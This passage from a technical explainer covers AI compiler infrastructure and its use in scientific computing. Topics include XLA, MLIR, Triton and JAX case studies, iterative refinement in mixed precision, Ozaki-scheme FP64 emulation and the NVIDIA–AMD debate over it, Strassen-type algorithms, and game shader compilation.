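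The fused kernels in real AI programs are much larger. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026), in *XLA from the Trenches*, sampled about 200,000 programs that ran on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The largest fusions with a matrix multiplication contained about 700 operations, and the largest purely element-by-element fusions contained about 5,900. On TPUs, XLA also tiles the fused operations, so each tile passes through all of them in fast on-chip memory before the result goes back to global memory.

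Such aggressive rewriting produces errors. The worst ones give wrong numbers without a crash, and a scientist could mistake the result for physics. Google's engineers test XLA with nearly 200,000 test cases, but some bugs still get through. They now run extra checks during the daily search for faster settings, comparing the output for each tile size tried with the output of the default setting. The same team uses AI agents to write more tests and draft fixes, which people review. This work has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. Because the extra checks run inside the speed search, stopping the search would stop them too.

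### MLIR and LLVM, the shared foundations

Compilers for C++, Rust and Julia also use LLVM, the toolkit behind XLA's own GPU code generators. LLVM supplies a low-level intermediate representation, a large set of optimisations, and back ends for many CPUs and for NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs. Triton usually compiles through LLVM. AMD's C++ compiler for GPUs also builds on it, so an improvement to the shared AMD back end can speed up both a fluid simulation and a Triton kernel. Chip makers write much of this back-end code. Some also add their own compilation routes, such as the one in NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*.

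LLVM's representation is too low-level for some purposes. A matrix multiplication reaches it as a loop of loads, multiplications and additions, which a compiler can hardly recognise as a GEMM that it could tile or hand to cuBLAS. MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), part of the LLVM project, solves this by representing programs at several levels. Each level is a dialect, a set of operations and data types. The linear algebra dialect, for instance, has a single operation for matrix multiplication. MLIR's built-in transformations can replace it with three nested loops, and later ones turn the loops into code closer to the chip's instructions. Engineers call each such replacement lowering.

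A team building a new compiler with MLIR can define only the dialect it lacks and reuse existing ones. In 2019 Tillet and colleagues had to extend LLVM's representation to add tiles, but today Triton-IR is an MLIR dialect. XLA's newer GPU code generators also use MLIR. The framework is not specialized for neural networks, although AI companies have paid for much of its development and its dialects for dense arrays are among the most mature.

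### Triton kernels inside scientific programs

Triton normally compiles a kernel when a Python program first calls it, but most large simulations are written in C++ or Fortran and don't run Python. *Leveraging AI Ecosystem for Portable and Sustainable GPU Kernels in HPC* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, ARRAY workshop, 2026) presents a framework that compiles Triton kernels in advance into shared objects, which are files of compiled code that other programs can load. The kernels have a C interface, so C++ and Fortran simulations can call them much as they call cuBLAS routines.

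The team, from North Carolina State University and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, then replaced kernels in representative HPC workloads with simpler Triton versions. The Triton code ran unchanged on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. It was nearly as fast as the native kernels where the calculation divided naturally into tiles, but the tile model worked less well for irregular kernels.

Because performance is nearly equal, a scientist with a well-tuned CUDA kernel would not get a faster simulation by switching. She would get shorter code, and she could move it to an AMD machine such as Frontier without writing a second version. This would be very useful to groups that maintain separate code for each vendor.

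Irregular kernels do worse in Triton, for example when they process a sparse matrix with uneven rows. Triton's tiles have sides that are powers of two. If every cell of a mesh has seven neighbours, each matrix row has seven entries and fits a tile of 8 with one slot idle. If a few cells have 40 neighbours, a simple kernel needs a tile of 64 for every row, and a row with seven entries leaves 57 slots idle. A programmer can reduce the waste by sorting the rows by length, but this makes the code more complicated. GROMACS also does some wasted work to keep its computation regular, by grouping atoms into clusters.

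Number formats are another obstacle. According to the slides of the Scalable Tools Workshop's *Triton for HPC* (2024), Triton did not support FP64, the minimum for most HPC applications, and adding it would require further tuning. Support may have improved since then. Triton also reached only about 80 per cent of the speed of CUDA kernels, according to the slides, and the owners of scientific libraries may have had little reason to rewrite code that specialists had been debugging for more than 20 years. The shared objects of Zhao and colleagues weaken this last objection, because a group can now replace one kernel without changing the rest of its Fortran code.

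### One source code, tuned separately for each chip

The most detailed figures on Triton's portability come from kernels for language models. Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025), in *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, compared several implementations of attention on NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's MI250, which date from 2020 and 2021. Their lengths differ enormously:

| Implementation of attention | Lines of code | Chips |
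|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch version | 29 | NVIDIA and AMD |
| Triton, tuned by hand | 1,049 | NVIDIA and AMD |
| Triton with autotuning | 1,100 | NVIDIA and AMD |
| flash_attn, AMD version | 52,489 | AMD |
| flash_attn, original | 69,197 | NVIDIA |

The 29-line version was 6 to 13 times slower than the specialised library on each chip. The autotuned Triton kernel ran at 0.78 to 2.3 times the library's speed, with the same source code on both chips. AMD had changed more than 40 per cent of the original flash_attn by hand to get top speed on the MI250. Line counts somewhat overstate Triton's advantage, since flash_attn is a collection of hand-written fragments for many shapes and formats, and any one user needs only some of them.

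Much like ATLAS, the autotuner searched for the fastest variant by timing candidates on the chip. The candidates differed in settings such as tile size, with up to a thousand combinations for each array shape. The team allowed up to 24 hours per chip, and compilation took about 80 per cent of that time.

The same source code ran on both chips, but each chip needed different settings to run it fastest. Using one chip's best settings on the other cut performance by at least 20 per cent, and in the worst case the A100 reached only 7 per cent of its tuned speed. Some settings that worked on one chip were invalid on the other. Few developers do this tuning. Of 57 Triton kernels in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, seven used autotuning.

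A second kernel, for a normalisation step, gave more mixed results. On the MI250 it was on average more than 20 per cent faster than the CUDA version, which the team had converted automatically for AMD. On the A100 it mostly reached 91 to 98 per cent of the CUDA version's speed, but only 60 to 90 per cent on small inputs. The cause was a missing FP16 optimisation in the Triton compiler, and changing the settings could not fix it.

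The study includes no scientific kernels, but this kind of tuning isn't specific to attention, so a Triton kernel for a simulation would presumably also need separate tuning on each chip.

Intel's GPUs need further compiler work. *ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming* (2025) added intermediate compilation stages for warps and for individual chip instructions. According to *Xe-Forge*, ML-Triton's kernels on Intel GPUs reach over 95 per cent of the speed of expert-written ones.

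### JAX for verification, materials and molecules

Scientists who use JAX often have to recast their problem as dense arrays first. Sometimes this is where most of the gain comes from.

Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance that a random system meets a requirement, for example that a network protocol finishes within ten steps. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, present Tessa, a tool for this. In their running example, Tessa calculates the probability that N professors all finish a poll in time. At each step every professor is away, filling in the poll or done, and moves between these states with given probabilities. Twelve professors have 3^12 = 531,441 joint states.

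Established tools such as Storm can store every possible transition in a sparse matrix. One professor has five possible transitions, and all the professors move at once, so the matrix for twelve has 5^12, or about 244 million, non-zero entries. Tessa keeps the probabilities of the 531,441 states in an array with twelve dimensions of size three and expresses each step as operations on that array, without building the matrix. It updates one professor's dimension at a time, which takes about 19 million multiplications per step for all twelve. JAX and XLA compile these operations for a GPU.

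In the team's test, Tessa's running time barely rose with the number of steps, even with compilation included. It still grew exponentially with the number of professors, though from a much lower base. Storm is highly optimised for CPUs, so the comparison reflects both a new method and a faster kind of chip. The developers say Tessa is not the best choice for every model, because existing tools already handle sparse models well.

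JAX can also differentiate a program automatically. Its developers built this feature with training in mind, because neural networks learn by using derivatives, and Tessa uses it to search for unknown transition probabilities.

In materials science, engineers want to predict how a composite will behave as a whole from a CT scan of its internal structure. A common method uses Fourier transforms on a three-dimensional grid, and large scans exhaust the memory of a GPU. A cube with 4,096 points in each direction has about 69 billion points, so a single FP32 value per point takes 275 gigabytes. Hauck, Kabel and Gauger (2025), in *Performance Benchmarking of Tensor Trains for Quantum-Inspired Homogenization*, used a compressed format, the tensor train, instead. It represents each entry of an array as a product of small matrices:

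T(i₁, …, iₙ) = A₁(i₁) A₂(i₂) ⋯ Aₙ(iₙ).

If there are n indices with p values each, and the matrices have at most r rows and columns, storage falls from pⁿ numbers to about n × p × r². The cube with 4,096 points per side needs 36 indices with two values each, so with r = 100 it takes 720,000 numbers, or about 3 megabytes.

The rank r has to stay small for this to work, but ordinary arithmetic increases it. Adding two tensor trains adds their ranks, and multiplying them entry by entry multiplies their ranks, so the product of two trains with r = 100 could need 10,000 times the storage. The program therefore has to compress its results repeatedly. Hauck and colleagues implemented a compression method that works better with short number formats, which matters on TPUs because their precision is limited.

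They wrote the operations in JAX and compared CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. The adapted method handled grids of 300 million to 70 billion points, which were too large for the best available GPU program based on Fourier transforms. The scaling depended on the geometry, and the method so far suits only fairly simple structures, because a complicated one needs a large r. The larger grids were possible because of the tensor-train mathematics, which earlier researchers had developed for CPUs and which JAX allowed to run on GPUs and TPUs.

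*Apax* (Schäfer, Segreto and colleagues, 2025) describes a JAX package for molecular dynamics that trains neural networks to imitate quantum calculations of the energy of a group of atoms, then uses them to simulate the atoms. The force on an atom is the negative slope of the energy as the atom moves, so the package computes forces by automatic differentiation. Because these forces come from a neural network, the package is only partly an example of science beyond machine learning. One of its models ran up to 10 times as fast as a performance-optimised version of Allegro, a competing neural-network model, and was more accurate. The two models have different designs, so the compiler can account for only part of the speedup.

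Apax shows the extra work that tracing can add to a simulation. XLA needs every array shape when it compiles, but the number of neighbours differs from one group of atoms to another. Each new shape forces a recompilation that takes a few seconds, which would be far too slow to repeat for every batch of training data. Apax therefore pads the arrays with zeros to a standard size. One option rounds the neighbour list up to the next multiple of 2,000, so a list of 12,300 entries becomes 14,000, which adds 14 per cent more work. Fluid simulations that refine their mesh as they run would have the same problem whenever the number of cells changed.

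### LAPIS: from PyTorch to portable C++

Some projects reuse compiler foundations from AI without using the neural-network compilers. One example is *LAPIS* (2025), a compiler that Kelley and Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories built on MLIR. A common use for it is a C++ simulation that replaces a slow quantum calculation with a PyTorch neural network. Connecting the two usually takes a lot of extra code. LAPIS translates the Python part into C++ source code for Kokkos, the portable programming layer that Trilinos uses, and the scientist compiles it with the rest of the simulation.

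LAPIS's main addition to MLIR is a dialect that matches the constructs of Kokkos. When lowering a program to this dialect, LAPIS can replace a matrix multiplication with a call to Kokkos Kernels. Otherwise, it writes out the operation as nested parallel loops and assigns them to the chip's levels of parallelism. With three nested loops on a GPU, the outermost runs over thread blocks, the middle one over groups of threads and the innermost over the threads within each group.

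This second route has to deal with irregular work. When LAPIS compiles a loop over the rows of a sparse matrix, it inserts code that estimates the typical row length while the program runs and sets the size of the innermost groups accordingly. If a group is too small, each load from memory fetches numbers that no thread uses, and if it is too large, some threads sit idle. Triton has no counterpart to this and, to the knowledge of Kelley and Rajamanickam, does not support sparse linear algebra at all.

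They tested one sparse and two dense operations on AMD's MI300A, NVIDIA's H100 and Intel's Granite Rapids CPUs, and report speeds that match hand-optimised code. Three operations are a small sample, but the sparse result suggests that AI compilers do poorly on irregular problems because of the tile model and the choice of operations, not because of MLIR itself.

### What is general and what is specific to neural networks

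The parts of this software differ a great deal in how closely they depend on neural networks.

| Part | Tie to neural networks | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM's optimisations and back ends | None | C++ simulations on CPUs and GPUs |
| MLIR | Dense-array dialects are among the most mature | LAPIS |
| Autotuning | None in the method | Matrix and Fourier libraries since the 1990s |
| Tracing and fusion in XLA | Needs fixed array shapes | Tessa, tensor trains, apax |
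| Triton's tile compiler | Favours dense tiles and short number formats | Regular scientific kernels |
| Finished kernels for attention and normalisation | Complete, apart from scientific programs that contain such networks | Few |

The finished kernels are the easiest to identify as AI work, because their names and mathematics show their purpose. They are also short. The autotuned attention kernel, for example, has 1,100 lines, and much of its speed comes from the compiler, which regular scientific kernels can also use.

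The purpose of a change in the middle rows is harder to establish. If an engineer improves XLA's fusion rules to train a language model faster, the next release also speeds up a heat-flow program with the same pattern of operations. The FP16 optimisation that Triton lacked would mainly help neural networks, but it would also help any simulation that does part of its arithmetic in 16 bits.

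## Which numerical methods do simulation and AI training share?

Simulations and AI training both rely on matrix multiplication, and they combine short and long number formats in similar ways. During training, the chip computes the changes to a neural network's weights mostly in BF16 or FP8 and adds them to a copy of the weights in FP32. The FP32 copy is necessary because the changes are small. The first BF16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1 gives 1 again. Iterative refinement, a method numerical analysts have long used to solve linear equations, divides the work between short and long formats in the same way.

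### Solve roughly, then correct

To solve Ax = b, a program usually starts with LU factorisation, which splits A into two triangular matrices and takes nearly all the time. Iterative refinement does this expensive step in a short format and the cheap steps around it in a long one:

1. Copy A into FP32 and factor the copy into L and U.
2. Use L and U to compute a first solution x.
3. In FP64, compute the residual r = b − Ax with the original A.
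4. Use the same L and U to solve Ad = r for a correction d.
5. Add d to x in FP64 and return to step 3 until the residual is small enough.

The same idea works for a single equation, 3x = 1, on a calculator that divides to only two digits. It gives x = 0.33. The residual, computed exactly, is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and dividing that by 3 gives a correction of 0.0033, so x becomes 0.3333. The next residual is 0.0001, and x becomes 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the divisions are accurate to only two.

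The residual must be computed in the long format because b and Ax agree in their leading digits, so the subtraction leaves only the trailing ones. If the calculator rounded 3 × 0.3333 = 0.9999 to two digits, it would get 1.0, and the residual would be zero even though x was still wrong.

### When refinement converges

The condition number of a matrix, κ, measures how much a small relative error in the input can grow in the solution. With κ = 10^4, an error of one part in a billion in b can become one part in 100,000 in x. Rounding during the factorisation has the same effect as a small error in A. Each round of refinement therefore multiplies the remaining error by roughly κu, where u is the largest relative rounding error of the short format. The method converges if

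κ × u < 1.

The table applies this rule and counts the corrections needed to bring the error below FP64's own rounding error, 1.1 × 10^−16.

| Format for the factorisation | Largest κ | Corrections if κ = 100 | Corrections if κ = 10^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 3 | 4 |
| FP16 | 2 × 10^3 | 12 | Does not converge |
| BF16 | 256 | 39 | Does not converge |

For κ = 10^4 and FP32, κu is about 6 × 10^−4. The first solve leaves an error of that size, and the four corrections reduce it to 3.6 × 10^−7, 2.1 × 10^−10, 1.3 × 10^−13 and 7.5 × 10^−17. To reach the last two values, the program has to compute the residual in a format longer than FP64. With an FP64 residual, the error stalls near κ × 1.1 × 10^−16, or about 10^−12. Refinement reaches that level after three corrections, and an ordinary FP64 solver can have an error of that size too.

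These limits leave out constants that depend on the matrix. *A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020) cites an analysis in which Carson and Higham put the limit for FP16 at about 10^4, five times the figure in the table. FP16 also has a narrow range, so a program may have to rescale the matrix first.

Beyond the limit, the rough factors can still be useful. *Newton's Method in Three Precisions* (2023) warns that refinement with half-precision (16-bit) factors may converge slowly or diverge, and suggests using the factors as a preconditioner. The program multiplies both sides of the equation by U⁻¹L⁻¹, which would turn A into the identity matrix if the factors were exact. It then solves the new system with a method such as GMRES, which adds one direction in each round and combines all of them to make the residual as small as possible. The condition number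 that matters is now that of U⁻¹L⁻¹A, which can be much smaller than that of A even when the factors are inexact, according to *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (2026).

### What a correction costs

For n = 10,000, the factorisation takes (2/3)n³ operations, or about 6.7 × 10^11. A correction takes about 4n², or 4 × 10^8, half for the residual and half for the solves with L and U. One factorisation therefore takes as many operations as nearly 1,700 corrections.

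The gap in running time is smaller, because a correction uses each matrix entry only once and memory bandwidth limits its speed. On the example chip from the first section, the factorisation takes at least 67 milliseconds at peak speed. A correction has to load 800 megabytes of A in FP64 and 400 megabytes of factors in FP32, which takes 1.2 milliseconds, so four corrections add about 7 per cent to the running time. In practice they add more, because GPUs handle triangular solves poorly when each unknown depends on the ones before it.

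Refinement also needs more memory, 1.2 gigabytes instead of 0.8, because it has to keep the original A to compute the residuals. An FP64 solver can overwrite A with its factors.

Whether this saves time depends mostly on how much faster the chip is in the short format. On many processors FP32 is about twice as fast as FP64, and *Mixed Precision Iterative Refinement with Adaptive Precision Sparse Approximate Inverse Preconditioning* (2023) traces the use of FP32 factors for this reason to 2006. The gap is far larger on some recent GPUs. NVIDIA's B300 does about 75 teraflops (10^12 operations a second) in FP32 and 1.25 in FP64, according to Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026). At those peaks, the example factorisation would take 0.53 seconds in FP64 and 0.009 seconds in FP32. The benefit is less certain for sparse systems, because factoring a sparse matrix may take little more time than a few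 corrections.

### HPL-MxP against the standard benchmark

The TOP500's HPL benchmark must run in FP64, but its companion HPL-MxP allows a factorisation in a shorter format followed by refinement with GMRES, as Dongarra and Luszczek (2026), in *HPL-MxP benchmark*, describe. Its score counts the operations that a full-precision solve would have needed and divides them by the time taken, so a score nine times as high means about a ninth of the time for the same problem. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives these results, in exaflops (10^18 operations a second):

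| System | HPL | HPL-MxP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.81 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.01 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 1.35 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.20 | 7.9 | 3.6 |

LineShine ranks first on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP because it has no accelerators for short formats. SoftBank's CHIE-4 has the largest ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL performance on the June list, at 24.4. A high ratio can mean that a machine is very fast in short formats or that it is slow in FP64.

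Few simulations could achieve a ninefold gain. HPL-MxP uses an artificial matrix with large entries on its diagonal, which make it easy to factor in a low-precision format, without even searching each column for its largest entry. A matrix from a combustion model may have a condition number far above the FP16 limit, and most simulations spend little time on dense solves.

### Weather forecasts in single precision

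A weather model can run almost entirely in FP32 (single precision), without any refinement, if rounding errors stay well below the errors already in the forecast. At 288 kelvin (15 °C), neighbouring FP32 numbers are 0.00003 degrees apart, a much smaller difference than any weather station thermometer can measure.

Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reported in 2017 that running the centre's global model mostly in FP32, at a grid spacing of 50 kilometres, improved computational efficiency by about 40 per cent and produced forecasts almost as good as those in FP64. They kept a few sensitive calculations in FP64, such as the preparation of coefficients for the model's spectral transforms.

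In May 2021 ECMWF moved its operational forecasts to FP32, which halved the memory needed for each number, and found no loss of accuracy. It used the saved computing time to improve its ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. Increasing the number of atmospheric layers in the ensemble from 91 to 137 made its forecasts better on the same computer.

Climate models are harder to convert because they run for much longer and include very slow processes. Suppose a deep layer of soil should warm by one degree in a century, and the model advances in steps of ten minutes. Each step should add 0.0000002 degrees, which is far less than half the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers, so the sum rounds back to the old temperature every time and the soil never warms. A programmer can fix this by keeping that variable in FP64 or by storing only its difference from a starting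 value, but she has to find every such variable first.

### Why FP64 fell behind

Circuits for longer formats take up more space because a simple multiplier has to combine every significant bit of one number with every significant bit of the other. That is 53 × 53 = 2,809 combinations in FP64, 576 in FP32 and 16 in the more precise version of FP8. A designer can therefore fit many FP8 multipliers in the space of one FP64 multiplier, and most buyers of data-centre GPUs now want the FP8 multipliers for AI. They may soon want even shorter formats. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU at 50,000 teraflops for running language models in NVFP4, its four-bit format.

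Chip makers publish two FP64 rates. The vector rate applies to any calculation, while the matrix rate applies only to matrix multiplication. The figures below, in teraflops, are from Hardwareluxx and ServerNews' *Стране нужен FP64*, a Russian report from April 2026:

| GPU | Vector FP64 | Matrix FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 34 | 67 |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 37 | 37 in hardware, 150 with emulation |
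| NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 1.25 | 1.25 in hardware |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 200 with emulation |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| AMD MI430X (due in 2027) | 288 (projected) | Not given separately |

NVIDIA's FP64 vector rate has not improved since the H100 came out in 2022, and its hardware matrix rate has fallen. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* noted in February 2025 that many customers who moved to Blackwell would pay more for less FP64 speed, and suggested buying used H100s.

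### How tensor cores can produce FP64 results

NVIDIA emulates FP64 in software, building each result from many operations in shorter formats. Its cuBLAS library does this with the Ozaki scheme, which treats the entries of each matrix as long integers and splits them into pieces that the tensor cores can multiply.

The first version of the scheme, Ozaki-I, works like long multiplication on paper. It splits each entry of the matrices A and B into pieces with fewer bits. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, so if each piece holds seven bits and a sign, every entry needs eight pieces, and multiplying all pieces of A by all pieces of B takes 64 matrix products. The library then shifts these products into position and adds them up.

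Ozaki-II multiplies numbers by using their remainders. To multiply 12 by 13, a program can take the remainders of both numbers after division by 5, 6 and 7. For 12 these are 2, 0 and 5, and for 13 they are 3, 1 and 6. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 1, 0 and 2, and 156 is the only number below 210 with those remainders. Each divisor needs only one small multiplication. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the sums can be about 119 bits long, and 16 divisors of up to 256 are enough to recover them. The tensor cores then do 16 matrix products instead of 64, though converting to and from remainders takes extra time.

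Emulation can be slower when the entries in a row differ widely in size. The integers in a row share one scale, set by the largest entry. If another entry is a million times smaller, its first 20 bits are zeros, so the scheme needs about 73 bits to keep all its digits. Ozaki-I would then need 11 pieces per entry and 121 products. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to measure such hidden overheads, including how speed depends on the range of the input values. It cites speed-ups of up to 13.2 times for FP64 matrix multiplication.

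NVIDIA added FP64 emulation to cuBLAS in an update to version 13.0 of its CUDA toolkit. According to NVIDIA's Bayraktar (2025), users have to switch it on, after which it also applies to libraries that call cuBLAS. The software uses the FP64 hardware in cases the emulation can't handle. One of NVIDIA's examples is ecTrans, ECMWF's library for spectral transforms, whose matrix products ran 2.4 times as fast with emulation.

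Ozaki-II followed after a year of further work. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах*, the new cuBLAS multiplies FP64 matrices 10 to 23 times as fast as the FP64 hardware does on one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, with the largest gains on the largest matrices. That card has few FP64 units, so the speedup looks larger than it would on a chip with more of them. On Rubin, the emulated rate of 200 teraflops is about six times the vector rate.

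### The dispute between NVIDIA and AMD

Dan Ernst, who runs supercomputing products at NVIDIA, argued in January 2026 that emulated FP64 results are at least as accurate as those from FP64 hardware. Nicholas Malaya of AMD replied that emulation does quite well on some benchmarks but that its value in real physical simulations is not obvious. ServerNews' *FP64 у вас ненастоящий* summarises the exchange, which The Register first reported.

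Ernst's claim is plausible for a single matrix multiplication. The hardware rounds after nearly every addition, while the Ozaki scheme adds integers exactly and, if it uses enough pieces, rounds only at the end. Malaya instead objects that the emulated kernels don't fully follow the IEEE standard for floating-point numbers, which has rules for positive and negative zero, infinities and invalid results. He also says they work best on well-conditioned problems such as the HPL benchmark, and he expects trouble in materials science and combustion codes. He adds that they take about twice the memory, which the arithmetic above supports, because eight one-byte pieces take as much space as the FP64 number they came from. Ernst answered that for most HPC users, incomplete compliance with the standard is not a big problem.

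In April Malaya made a broader objection, that the Ozaki scheme speeds up only matrix multiplication. AMD's own profiling found that fewer than 10 per cent of HPC applications can use it. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (2026) reports that the company repeated the figure at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November, by then adding that the scheme could take up to three times as much memory. AMD was promoting the MI430X, a GPU with far more FP64 hardware, but the formula from the second section supports its objection. If matrix multiplication becomes six times as fast, a program that spends 90 per cent of its time there runs four times as fast, but one that spends 30 per cent there gains only a third.

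NVIDIA replies that more FP64 hardware would not help most scientific programs either, because loading data limits their speed. The MI430X should reach 288 teraflops in FP64 and load up to 23.3 × 10^12 bytes a second, according to Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026). A sparse matrix-vector product does about one operation for every six bytes loaded, so under the roofline model it could not exceed 3.9 teraflops on this chip, just over one per cent of the peak. Rubin's 33 teraflops would be more than enough for this kernel. The weakest part of AMD's case is that its list of workloads needing strong FP64 vector performance begins with sparse iterative solvers.

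The list also includes classical molecular dynamics, but GROMACS computes its forces on the GPU in FP32. High-order finite elements, which engineers use to calculate stress and flow, are a better example because they do much more arithmetic on each number they load. At that bandwidth, any kernel that does more than about 1.4 operations per byte could use more than 33 teraflops. Emulation won't help a kernel that isn't a matrix multiplication.

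AMD's and NVIDIA's products differ less than their arguments suggest. Malaya said AMD will support the Ozaki scheme on its chips, since it is only software, and NVIDIA advertises FP64 hardware as well as emulation. IT-Online's *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (2026) gives 5 petaflops of native FP64 for a Rubin system of up to 144 GPUs. That is about 35 teraflops per GPU, close to the 33 in the table. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and two US national laboratories, Berkeley and Los Alamos, have chosen Rubin for new machines. Oak Ridge chose AMD's MI430X for Discovery, the successor to Frontier, and France will use the same chip in its first exascale computer.

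In November NVIDIA also announced Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific work that it expects to sell in 2028. The company promises more than 50,000 CUDA cores, its basic arithmetic units, and hardware that speeds up access to sparse data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did not say whether it would shift resources back to native FP64. Ernst has mentioned native FP64 matrix hardware in NVIDIA's HPC products but gave no figures. The MI430X figures are also uncertain, since AMD (2026) labels them engineering projections.

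AI research also gives governments a reason to want FP64. Darío Gil, the US energy department's under secretary for science, described the usual sequence in ServerNews' *Американская «Миссия Генезис» будет во многом полагаться на «ненастоящие» FP64-вычисления*. Researchers run an accurate FP64 simulation to generate the data they need to train a neural network that imitates it. They then run the network, which is often 10 to 100 times as fast. Gil said the heads of both NVIDIA and AMD had assured him that they would keep supporting FP64.

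### Faster algorithms for matrix multiplication

Every kernel so far has used the school method, in which multiplying two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He multiplied sums and differences of entries so that unwanted terms cancel. For example, the top right entry of C = AB is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, and Strassen obtains it from two of his seven products:

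A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂.

The term A₁₁B₂₂ appears once with each sign, so it cancels. Strassen's method reuses both products to compute other entries. The entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can apply the method again to each of the seven smaller products.

The saving mostly disappears on a GPU. For two 4096 × 4096 matrices in FP32, one round of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the 13.7 milliseconds of arithmetic on the example chip, or 1.7 milliseconds. It also requires 18 additions of 2048 × 2048 matrices, which move 0.9 gigabytes and take 0.9 milliseconds if the program does them one at a time. At best the kernel becomes 6 per cent faster. In FP64, at the same arithmetic speed, the additions would take 1.8 milliseconds and the kernel would be slightly slower. Strassen's method also has weaker guarantees against rounding error.

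Google DeepMind has used AI to search for better ways to multiply matrices. In 2022 its AlphaTensor system found methods tailored to specific chips that multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than the school method. Strassen's method also beat the school method in those tests, so the gain over Strassen was smaller. In May 2025 the company presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models write candidate programs and automatic tests select the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in that setting for 56 years. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon published a 48-multiplication version that doesn't need complex numbers.

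The scheme is a real mathematical advance, but saving 2 per cent of multiplications saves little time compared with the time spent moving data. There is little sign that the standard GPU libraries have adopted it. AlphaEvolve's practical gains came from tiling, the subject of the first section. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, which made that kernel 23 per cent faster and cut total training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5 per cent of training time. AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel up to 32.5 per cent faster, again without a new way of multiplying matrices.

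Everyday kernels use algorithms that save multiplications mainly for complex numbers. The product (a + bi)(c + di) normally takes four real multiplications, or four matrix products when a, b, c and d are matrices. Another method needs only three, and cuBLAS has long offered it as a separate routine. The new cuBLAS needs only two when it uses emulation.

The method is probably based on the remainders in Ozaki-II. With the divisor 13, for example, 5 × 5 = 25 leaves the remainder 12, as −1 does, so 5 can stand in for i, the square root of −1. To compute (2 + 3i)(1 + 2i), a program replaces i by 5 and gets 17 × 11 = 187, which leaves the remainder 5. It then replaces i by −5 and gets (−13) × (−9) = 117, which leaves 0. Apart from adding multiples of 13 to either part, only −4 + 7i fits both remainders, so the program finds the correct product with two multiplications instead of four.

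AI training rarely uses complex matrices, but many quantum calculations in chemistry and materials science spend most of their time multiplying them, so this improvement mainly benefits scientists.

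## How do graphics and industry use the same software?

Many games now run neural networks on the same kind of matrix hardware that AI developers use for training. Chip factories and databases depend more on other GPU software, such as kernels for sorting, searching and geometry.

### How a shader reaches the chip

A shader is a GPU kernel that helps draw an image. A pixel shader, for example, runs once for every pixel a surface covers and calculates that pixel's colour from the lights, the material and the viewing angle. Compute shaders do general calculations in thread blocks, much like CUDA kernels.

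Game developers often write shaders in HLSL, the shader language of Microsoft's graphics interface DirectX. They can't know which GPU each player owns, so compilation happens in two stages. Microsoft's compiler translates HLSL into DXIL, an intermediate representation derived from LLVM's, and the game's shaders ship in that form. On the player's computer, the chip maker's graphics driver turns DXIL into instructions for that chip. Vulkan, a rival interface from the industry consortium Khronos, works the same way with an intermediate representation named SPIR-V. CUDA programs can also ship in an intermediate form, PTX, which NVIDIA's driver translates on the user's machine.

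The second stage, the back end, does much the same job for a shader as for an AI kernel. It assigns registers, groups loads from memory and orders the instructions. LLVM's back end for AMD chips accepts both kinds of program. Pixel shaders also use circuits that AI kernels don't, such as those that look up textures.

A driver may have to compile thousands of shaders while somebody is playing, which makes the game stutter. Microsoft now offers players shaders precompiled for their GPUs. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) opened this service to all users of its Xbox app for PCs, and AMD extended it to all its RDNA gaming GPUs.

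### Neural networks inside games

The most common neural network in games does upscaling. The game draws each frame at, say, 1920 × 1080 pixels, which is a quarter of the pixels in a 4K image, and the network fills in the rest. The network takes in the small frame, the previous upscaled frame and a record of how far each point has moved between the two. NVIDIA's version is DLSS, and AMD and Intel have their own.

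A second use is denoising. To render realistic lighting, the GPU follows random light rays through the scene. The noise in the result falls with the square root of the number of rays, so halving it takes four times as many. Games can trace only a few rays per pixel, so a neural network estimates the clean image from the noisy one.

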